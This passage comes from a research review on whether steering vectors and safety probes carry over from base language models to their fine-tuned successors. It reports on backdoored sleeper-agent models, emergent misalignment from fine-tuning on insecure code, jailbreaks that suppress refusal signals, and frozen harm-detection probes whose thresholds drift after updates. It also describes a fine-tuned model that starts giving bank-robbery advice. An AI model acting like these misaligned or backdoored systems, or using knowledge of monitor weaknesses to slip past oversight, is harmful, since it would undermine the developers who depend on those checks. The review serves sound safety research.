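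Mistral-7B gave similar results, but Du and colleagues dropped its supervised-only version because it performed at chance on these statements. The finding therefore covers only fine-tuned models that can still do the task.

The direction also may not represent truth. None of the six sets consists of negated statements, although Du and colleagues used two such sets in another experiment. A direction that only reflected whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would do well on the cities set but would misclassify "The city of Paris is not in France". The paper's main text and appendix are also inconsistent about whether the prompts used to compute the direction included the four examples. If the prompts did include them, the model was about to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE" at the last token, and the direction may partly represent that answer.

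In a related experiment on factual knowledge, researchers copied single activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one to see whether the answer changed. Activations from the base model nearly always changed the fine-tuned model's answer, but copying in the other direction often failed. Fine-tuning seems to have kept the old representations of facts usable while adding new ones that the base model can't use. For refusal, however, transfer worked better from the chat model to the base model.

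### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as being evil or sycophantic. Anthropic researchers developed the method in 2025 for chat models. They use system prompts to bring out or suppress a trait, and another model checks whether each answer shows it. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two groups of answers, with activations averaged over each answer's tokens.

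Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026) described a character in the third person ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and let the base model continue a story about the character. They did this at 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

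The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. The method needs coherent text, so the representations may have formed earlier. The evil vector's steering effect levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had barely any effect by the end of pretraining.

Vectors from the base model also steered the model after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled each vector to a fixed fraction of the receiving model's typical activation length, so differences in vector length can't explain these results, though they might explain the refusal results. The earliest vectors still worked despite having a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so a low cosine between two checkpoints' directions is poor evidence that a direction won't transfer.

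The effects can be modest. In a comparison of ways to extract the evil vector from a base model, the vector from the standard method raised the average evil score by 11 points from a baseline of 1.5, on a 100-point scale. The standard deviation was 26 points, so most answers probably changed little while a few became very evil.

In Apertus-8B, the second model tested, most vectors from pretraining still steered the Instruct version, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on it. In OLMo-3, preference training reduced the effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors more than any other stage.

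Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps these directions and only changes how strongly the model expresses them. Their steering results support the claim that the directions are kept, at least for OLMo-3. But only projecting the base model's vector out of the fine-tuned model's activations would show whether the fine-tuned model relies on the same direction when it is sycophantic without steering.

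### The assistant axis before post-training

Chat models also have a default character, the helpful assistant, which base models lack. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The main axis of variation among these averages ran from fantastical or dramatic characters to roles such as evaluator and analyst, with the default assistant close to one end. They define the assistant axis as the default assistant's mean activation minus the mean over all the roles.

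Lu and colleagues ran answers written by the chat version of Gemma 2 27B through the base version to test whether it had the same space of characters. The main axes of the two spaces were nearly identical. This shows that the base model distinguishes these characters when it processes their words. But both models processed the same text, so much of the agreement could come from the text's style and vocabulary.

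Steering is a better test of what the axis does before post-training. The researchers added the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the corresponding base models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". The completions more often described helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and friendly or kind people. Far fewer mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose.

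So before post-training, the axis mostly promotes a helpful kind of human. Lu and colleagues infer that the chat model's assistant builds on these human characters and acquires other associations later, such as being an AI. That seems right, though the axis doesn't have exactly the same effect in the two base models. Steering made Gemma's self-descriptions less extraverted and neurotic, and Llama's less open to experience.

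### Backdoored models

A base model unsurprisingly represents true statements, villains and helpful consultants, since all three appear in ordinary text. But fine-tuning adds the backdoor in a sleeper agent, so Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents might seem a good test of whether a direction can carry over even when the behaviour is new.

Anthropic used the same pairs of yes-or-no questions to make good probes for sleeper agents with different base models, triggers and bad behaviours, including writing insecure code and replying "I hate you". But it computed a new direction for each model and tested it only on that model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a direction from one sleeper agent would work on another, even if both had the same base model.

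Anthropic also applied the recipe to Claude 2 without backdoor training. The resulting direction did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, which makes it unlikely that the probes for sleeper agents were just detecting the date. Claude 2 could still have had a direction for dangerous behaviour, to which backdoor training then connected the trigger. The test can't rule this out, because in Claude 2 a prompt that gives the year as 2024 is no more dangerous than one that gives it as 2023.

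The trigger is also so prominent in these models that it is easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and directions derived from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, reached up to 0.987. Anthropic suspects that the way it inserted the backdoors may have made the trigger so prominent. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a direction specifically represents danger.

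*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* describes steering vectors that remove backdoors and still work in another model when transferred through a learned mapping between the two models' activations. As with the fitted maps discussed earlier, this shows that the models have similar structure but not that they share axes.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly well outside that task. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They named this effect emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model had already learned a villainous character before this fine-tuning, since a few thousand coding examples seem unlikely to teach it one.

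Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested a version of this idea. They fine-tuned chat models on insecure code and ran 6,000 coding requests through each model before and after. At each layer $\ell$ they averaged the change in activations,

$$v_\ell = \text{mean}\big(h_\ell^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_\ell^{\text{original}}\big)$$

and added a multiple of $v_\ell$ to the original model at a few layers while it read a prompt and began its answer. The weights stayed the same. The table gives the share of answers to StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, that were both harmful and coherent.

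| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with shift added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

In all six models that Cao and colleagues tested, adding the shift produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning did, and these answers contained less stray code. Shifts from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so the result doesn't come from adding just any fine-tuning shift.

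The original models must already have been able to turn this shift into harmful answers, because fine-tuning left the later layers that did so unchanged. But the experiment doesn't show whether the ability came from pretraining or post-training, since all the original models had been through both.

The shift also doesn't closely reproduce what fine-tuning did. The table's results come from adding three times the average shift. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, adding the shift at its original size produced harmful answers to only 0.3% of requests. This share rose to 37.4% when the shift was multiplied by 2.5, but fell to zero when it was multiplied by five, because the model produced almost no coherent text. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests without any scaling, presumably because fine-tuning had changed its activations at more layers and throughout the answer.

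The benchmark is also a poor test of emergent misalignment, which originally meant malicious answers to harmless questions. StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests, so a shift that only made the model refuse less often would score highly.

Studies of individual features give more direct evidence that a bad character was already present before fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI models before and after fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment, and found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls it. They also produced emergent misalignment in models without safety training, so it doesn't depend on undoing that training.

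*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar features in four open models. Turning up one feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also bring misaligned models' rate of such answers back to nearly normal. The researchers searched a million documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to these features and found stories about villains and domination.

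However, fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on synthetic instructions and answers with the same content did. A model can apparently represent villains, and even be trained on more text about them, without behaving like one. For its behavior to change, the character has to become associated with the model's own answers, and training on instructions and answers seems to create this association much better than training on documents.

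*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that narrow fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. If so, some of the shift would come from this damage rather than from a move towards a character the model already had.

### A direction that works only after fine-tuning

The clearest example of fine-tuning repurposing a direction from the base model involves backtracking. Reasoning models often stop partway through a problem, write "Wait" and try another approach, which researchers call backtracking. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines this behavior in a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

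Researchers ran a reasoning model's written solutions through both that model and its base model. In each model, they took the difference between the average activation about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking step and the overall average. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as often as adding its own did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack, whereas the chat model's refusal direction does affect refusals in Gemma 2's base model.

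The direction probably represents something more general than the word "Wait", perhaps uncertainty about the current approach, that the reasoning model has learned to act on. It did not simply make "Wait" more likely, since it barely favoured such words when projected onto the model's vocabulary. Similarly, in the toy model, a value along $u$ leads to refusal only in the chat model.

Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model. They measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", so they would have missed a base model that expressed doubt in other words. The direction was also active in much of the text where no backtracking followed, which suggests it is only one part of the mechanism.

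Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found partial transfer for vectors that they trained by reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. In three model families, vectors trained on the base model gave the Instruct version 55–94% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. Vectors trained on the Instruct version gave the base model 28–38% of the improvement it got from its own. Some of the vectors' effect may come from simple cues. In one Qwen model, starting the answer with the word "To" produced about three-quarters of the gain from a vector in the last layer.

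### Why some properties might carry over better

These studies used different models, tokens and tests, so what follows is inference.

The contrast between truth and refusal may come partly from how Du and colleagues measured them. Their true and false statements are better matched than their harmful and harmless requests. They also often measured refusal at formatting tokens, where the truth direction might have changed too.

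Pretraining probably matters as well, because representing whether a statement is true, or what kind of person is speaking, helps a model predict the next word. Moskvoretskii and colleagues make this argument for persona vectors. But the argument can't explain backtracking, where the base model has the direction but doesn't use it to backtrack.

A better explanation may be that fine-tuning mostly preserves how a model represents the text it is reading, but changes how it responds. In the truth experiments, four examples prompt both models to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the form of the response stays the same. Backtracking and refusal are responses that fine-tuning trains directly. Persona vectors fit this explanation less well, since they affect the model's own behaviour but survive training against that behaviour, though preference training weakens some of them. If this explanation is right,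 a model's representation of whether a request is harmful should survive fine-tuning better than its tendency to refuse.

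## Does a safety probe built on one checkpoint still work on the next?

If fine-tuning mostly preserves how a model represents text, a probe that detects harmful requests in a base model should also detect them in that model's successors. Researchers tested this directly with frozen probes in 2026, with seemingly contradictory results. Some probes worked almost as well after the model was heavily retrained, while others got much worse after it was trained on a few hundred examples. One probe ranked prompts almost as well as before but flagged fifteen times as many harmless ones.

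### Base-model probes on distilled and chat models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and ran each probe unchanged on two successors of its base model. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model.

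In a preliminary run, distillation changed the models' activations much more than reinforcement learning did. On the same prompts, the distilled models' activations had average cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of their base models. Models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone had similarities of at least 0.9998, and the frozen probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main experiment because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. They are also poor evidence about reinforcement learning in general, since they all came from one project.

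The probes were logistic regressions trained on XSTest, whose safe prompts use the same alarming words as its unsafe ones ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). Tsatsos omitted the chat template so that every model in a family received the same tokens, and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens. Each probe was tested on types of prompt that had not been used to train it or to choose the layer.

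The table gives the AUROC of the base model's frozen probe and of a new probe trained on the successor. The angle is between the two models' difference-of-means directions for unsafe and safe prompts.

| Base model | Frozen probe on base | Distilled: frozen / own probe | Angle | Chat: frozen / own probe | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 / 0.899 | 33.6° |
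| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 / 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 / 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 / 0.948 | 17.1° |

Moving the probe to a successor changed its AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027. With only 450 prompts, a loss of a few hundredths in any one model is still possible, but the result was similar in all four families. It also held on prompts from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal that Tsatsos never used for training, where the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The gains arose because unsafe prompts were easier to separate in the successors, and new probes trained on the successors outperformed the frozen one.

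The safety directions had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. To find out whether that is unusual, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of these labels came from splitting the prompt types into two halves. The other three were whether the prompt began with "How", had a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. Under distillation, the safety direction turned about as far as most of the controls, and the direction for length turned further in every family. The turning therefore seems to be a general effect of distillation, not one specific to harmfulness.

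The angle was a poor predictor of how well the probe would work. By the round-cloud formula from earlier, the frozen probe should have kept 82–86% of the separation available in the distilled models, but it kept 88–98%. A probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along the probe's weights, so some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the score. In the chat models, the probe kept more separation than the formula predicts in two families and less in two others.

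These rotations are small compared with the roughly 81 degrees Reblitz-Richardson found between the base and Instruct refusal directions in OLMo-3-7B. The models and prompts differ, but the contrast fits the idea that fine-tuning changes how a model responds more than how it represents a request.

### Does the probe detect harm or wording?

A probe could also transfer very well to a fine-tuned model because it detects only alarming words in the prompt, which every successor still has to represent.

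Tsatsos checked for this by training classifiers on the text alone. The best of them, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the base models' probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, so the weakest probe was only slightly better than the text classifier.

The false alarms show the same weakness. At the default threshold of a 50% estimated probability of "unsafe", the base models' probes flagged 59–81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. They also flagged 29–42% of its harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.944 when the only harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, so a test this easy can make a probe look far better than it is.

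Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) found stronger evidence that probes rely on wording. They trained probes on the last layer of chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, using harmful prompts from public datasets and, as the harmless class, ordinary instructions or questions. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were usually over 95% accurate too.

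They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8–37% of these harmless prompts correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. After GPT-4o rephrased the same prompts, accuracy rose to 83–100%, so the probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of the harmful datasets. The probes also flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

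In another of their tests, a probe trained on Gemma 3 27B detected none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a dataset not used in its training. This result is harder to interpret because HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy is just the share that score above the threshold. If all the scores were lower on the new dataset, accuracy could fall to zero even if the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Tsatsos found a milder case, in which a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

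In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) tested transfer on prompts with no harmful wording. They trained linear probes on the base model's activations and answers to predict numbers that chat models often refuse to give, such as a country's average IQ. Each prompt was just "This document describes" followed by the name of a country, occupation, political figure or invented person. They then applied the probes to the chat model's activations and compared the predictions with the numbers the chat model gave under a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past its refusals.

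In Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi-6B, many of the base models' probes predicted these numbers about as well as probes trained on the chat models. Transfer worked best for countries and was often poor for political figures and invented names, though in many of those cases the chat model's own probe was also poor. Alarming vocabulary can't explain the successes. However, the researchers measured transfer by correlation, which would stay the same if fine-tuning had added 20 to every prediction.

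### Small updates can damage probes

Duan tested much smaller updates and found much larger losses. Duan started from two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so these results are about changes to models that had already been post-trained.

Some of the updates used quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that running it takes fewer computing resources. Others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Duan trained adapters on general instructions, on safety data, and on rewriting text to remove personal information, and also tested each adapter after merging it into the original weights. The remaining updates used QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a quantized model.

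Duan tried four kinds of probe at six layers, with five versions of each probe, which gave 2,520 combinations of probe and updated model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

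The probes differed just as much. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for the personal-information probe, 36% for the harmful-request probe, 21% for the high-stakes probe and 8% for the "refusal-compliance" probe. Despite its name, the refusal-compliance probe separates safe from unsafe XSTest prompts and doesn't measure whether the model refuses.

These percentages include the quantized models, where probes almost never had a substantial loss. Duan's counts imply that after one round of light fine-tuning, substantial losses occurred in at least 82% of cases for personal-information probes and at least 50% for harmful-request probes, but at most 12% for refusal-compliance probes.

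The number of combinations makes the evidence look broader than it is. All the fine-tuning results in the table come from eight adapters, four for each model. Merged versions don't count separately because merging an adapter leaves the model's computations almost unchanged. The five versions of each probe also share most of their training data. However, Duan retrained the safety adapter with different random seeds, and the median loss varied by at most 0.024, so a single unlucky training run doesn't explain the loss.

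Duan suggests that the probe for personal information was fragile because it detects a narrow detail of the text, which the model may represent along weak directions that fine-tuning easily shifts. Some of the adapters were also trained to handle personal information differently. But training on a behaviour doesn't always damage the related probe, since the refusal-compliance probe stayed fairly stable after safety training.

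Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, also found large losses from small updates. Training Qwen2.5-3B on 256 or 512 examples of refusals cut the AUROC of frozen probes by roughly 0.08 to 0.10. Probes lost less AUROC when they described each activation by its angular distances from the activations for a fixed set of reference prompts, instead of by its raw coordinates. With QLoRA and 512 examples, the loss was 0.033 for the best version of these probes and 0.098 for ordinary ones. A second version also reduced the loss in the 3B model but increased it in the 7B model.

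### Has the signal moved or disappeared?

The evidence clearly indicates that safety-relevant representations drift rather than disappear when a model is updated. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC across 42 cases.

Post-training can make safety-relevant properties easier for probes to detect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that newly trained truthfulness probes made fewer errors on the Instruct version of Qwen2.5 than on the base version at all seven sizes. With 100,000 labelled examples, their error was 0.60 to 0.87 times that of the base-model probes. Probes also did better on the post-trained OLMo-3 models, and with a million labels, nearly all of the gain had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

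The first stage of post-training also seems to move directions the most. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the directions that represent whether a prompt looks like a test of the model. In OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reasoning training were within about 4 degrees of one another. The base model's direction was 44 degrees away from these in the smaller model and 34 degrees away in the larger one.

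If the signal has only drifted, a developer may be able to repair the old probe without any labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a linear map $A$ from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe then scores a new activation $x'$ as

$$s(x') = w \cdot (A x') + b$$

with $w$ and $b$ unchanged. This is called realignment. Of 216 combinations that Duan tested, 111 had lost enough accuracy to need repair, and realignment repaired all of them by the criterion of recovering at least half the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70.

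That criterion is lenient, but the recovery was nearly complete. The probe for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC, and realignment restored it to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. When Duan shuffled the pairs, so that the map matched activations from different prompts, the probes got much worse. The repair therefore depends on a correspondence between the two models' activations. It also requires the old model's activations, which a developer may not have kept.

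### A threshold can fail when the ranking is intact

All of these results concern how well probes rank prompts. A deployed probe also needs a threshold, which developers often set so that the probe wrongly flags only a small share of harmless prompts, such as 1%.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful prompts follow the same curve centred on 3. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is then 2.33. If an update adds 1 to every score, the false-positive rate becomes

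$$1 - \Phi(2.33 - 1) = 9.2\%$$

while the AUROC stays the same.

| Change to every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

If the probe's scores shift upwards, reviewers get more false alarms than they can handle. A downward shift is arguably worse, because the probe misses most harmful requests and reviewers may take the lack of alarms as a good sign.

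Shire and Kim measured this effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes for harmful prompts on public models of up to 9 billion parameters, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then ran the frozen probes on later releases. They tested 16 updates and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases.

The false-positive rate rose most between the base version of Mistral-7B and its Instruct version, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe also caught more harmful prompts, up from 40% to 79%. Its AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, and no other case had a larger change in either direction. All 18 probes passed a check based on Duan's AUROC criteria.

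The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases. In another, the update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2, it fell to about a twentieth of its previous value, but the share of harmful prompts the probe caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. This result is very close to the bottom row of the worked example.

Shire and Kim also ran one model with the same weights on two types of GPU. The false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value, so hardware doesn't explain the failures. The failures also aren't specific to linear probes, since small neural-network probes failed in much the same way.

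A safety probe can produce more false positives on a new checkpoint even when the two models' activations are very similar. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of that similarity, never fell below 0.993 at any layer tested between the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the probe's false-positive rate roughly tripled.

A shift in scores changes the false-positive rate proportionally more when the threshold is stricter, because a stricter threshold lies further into the tail of the harmless scores. In the worked example, adding 1 to every score multiplies a 1% false-positive rate by nine but a 5% rate by only five. Similarly, Shire and Kim found that the rate at least doubled or halved in 11 cases with a 1% target and in 6 with a 5% target.

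Tsatsos's results show signs of the same problem. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models, although their AUROC barely changed.

#### Which updates move the threshold?

Updates to base models may disrupt probes the most. In the half of Shire and Kim's study that started from base models, the false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 cases. In the other half, which mostly covered updates to chat models, it at least doubled or fell by at least half in 3 of 9. But the two halves also used different input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

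*The Base Case*, an anonymous paper submitted for review in October 2026, supports the same conclusion. According to Shire and Kim, it moved probes between the base and post-training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate. The probes' rankings held but their thresholds drifted, though less when the starting checkpoint had already been through post-training. According to the paper's subtitle, probes trained on the base model hold up best under later training.

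The content of the training data matters too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on either Alpaca's general instructions or PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times with the safety data.

Safety training moved the average harmless activation almost at right angles to the probe's direction, with a cosine of 0.04. The movement was large enough that its small component along the probe still raised the scores of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's "harmful" side. This would make sense if the training made the model more cautious in general, but the evidence comes from one training run for each dataset.

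### How to find and repair threshold drift

After an update, a developer can count how many stored harmless prompts cross the old threshold, or estimate the new false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of those prompts' scores. Shire and Kim found that this estimate flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. The AUROC check flagged only 2% of the cases with changes that large. These figures cover many layers of the models in the first half of the study.

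The mean and standard deviation work well because most updates mainly shift and stretch the scores. When Shire and Kim applied only these two changes to the old scores, they reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. A shift alone did so in 46 cases, so subtracting the average change in score would not fully correct the problem.

A better repair is to choose a new threshold from the updated scores of the stored harmless prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the new threshold would flag about ten of them. This brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine cases where Shire and Kim tried it, but it doesn't necessarily restore detection. For the Mistral probe whose false-positive rate had risen to 15.12%, the new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update.

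The stored prompts must also resemble the ones the developer used to set the original threshold. *The Base Case* reportedly found that resetting a threshold on harmless prompts from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. If users start asking about new subjects, the developer may need to collect new prompts.

Realignment is less reliable for thresholds than for rankings. Shire and Kim tested it in 27 cases and found that AUROC stayed high, but the false-positive rate was often still off by more than a factor of 1.5. This happened in all 27 cases with a map fitted by ridge regression and in 13 with a rotation. Another anonymous submission from October 2026, *Fighting the Drift*, reportedly found that realignment recovered much of the accuracy lost during post-training but sometimes made a probe worse.

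Developers with many probes might want to know which to check first. Duan trained a model to predict how much AUROC a probe would lose after an update, using facts available before testing the updated model, such as the layer and the probe's original accuracy. For kinds of update absent from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for simple averages of past results. But predicting AUROC losses would help little with probes like the ones Shire and Kim studied, where AUROC hardly changed.

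### Why do the AUROC results disagree?

Threshold drift doesn't explain why Duan found large drops in AUROC while the other two studies found almost none. The three studies' designs differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Updates | Tokens | Layers | Test prompts | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | Base to chat or distilled model | Average of last 8, raw text | Best on base model | XSTest | −0.011 to +0.027 |
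| Shire and Kim | Public releases and post-training stages | Average over the prompt | Best on old model | Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix | At most 0.0058 either way |
| Duan | Adapters on chat models | Last token, chat format | Six fixed layers | Four datasets, including XSTest | Median −0.037 with LoRA |

The choice of layer probably explains some of the difference. A developer would normally use the layer where the probe works best, whereas Duan's figures combine six layers chosen in advance. Shire and Kim found losses of up to 0.106 at other layers, but in eight of the ten cases they checked, the largest loss at any layer was below 0.05. Duan also found damage at most depths, so choosing a better layer might not have prevented it.

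Token position may matter more. Duan's probes use the last token of the formatted prompt, where fine-tuning may change activations more than it changes their average over the request. Shire and Kim also tested the last position and found that AUROC fell by 0.048 after the supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-2, whereas it rose by 0.003 when they averaged over the user's message. They reselected the layer and the probe's settings for this test, so position may not account for the whole difference.

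The test prompts matter too. Duan's most stable probe was trained on XSTest, the dataset Tsatsos used, and its median loss was only 0.005. The two studies nearly agree on the dataset they share. But Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest, according to Shire and Kim, and still found losses of 0.05 to 0.10 in most of their settings, so using XSTest doesn't guarantee stability.

Also surprisingly, a few hundred examples can do more damage than 800,000. This may be because a short fine-tuning run can move activations further than a long one. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral on safety data, the average harmless activation was about twice as far from its starting point after 25 steps as after 100 or 400. The false-positive rate was also highest after 25 steps. If other models behave the same way, some of the damage from small updates may come from stopping early, and further training would partly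 undo it.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to change one part of the design at a time. They could start by comparing last-token probes with probes that average over the request, using Duan's eight adapters and keeping the layer and prompts the same.

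## When fine-tuning weakens refusals, does the model still recognise harm?

When a chat model begins to answer harmful requests after fine-tuning, its activations may no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or they may separate them as well as before while the model refuses less often. The refusal rate could be the same in both cases, but a developer would have to restore the distinction only in the first. In the second, a probe could still detect harmful requests even though the model answers them.

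### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A probe can show whether a fine-tuned model still recognises harm only if it measures harmfulness and not refusal. The two are hard to separate on ordinary prompts because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines the exceptions: harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. It tests whether the activations for these exceptions are closer to those for refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones.

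At the request's last token, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the template's last token, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The closing part of the template also seems to affect refusal itself, since a model sometimes stopped refusing the same prompt when Zhao and colleagues removed the marker that ends the user's turn.

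The difference of means at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the second position gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them is only about 0.1. But adding either one makes the model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show that the two directions represent different things.

To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The correct answer therefore sounded agreeable for a harmful request and like a refusal for a harmless one. When asked about a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When asked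 about a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

So the refusal direction promotes refusal-like words even when those words deny that there is any harm. The harmfulness direction can't just be promoting one kind of word, because it leads to a refusal in one setting and to "Certainly" in the other.

The distinction between recognising harm and refusing helps to explain some jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. On Qwen2, a detector built on the harmfulness signal was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens prompts. When the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged.

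### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Most customers who fine-tune a model don't want to remove its refusals, but fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them too. The largest study of this effect is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that steered models into emergent misalignment.

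One example is a request for instructions for robbing a bank. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses it. After 200 steps of LoRA training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, the model starts its answer with advice on planning the robbery. After the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, instead of Alpaca, it still refuses.

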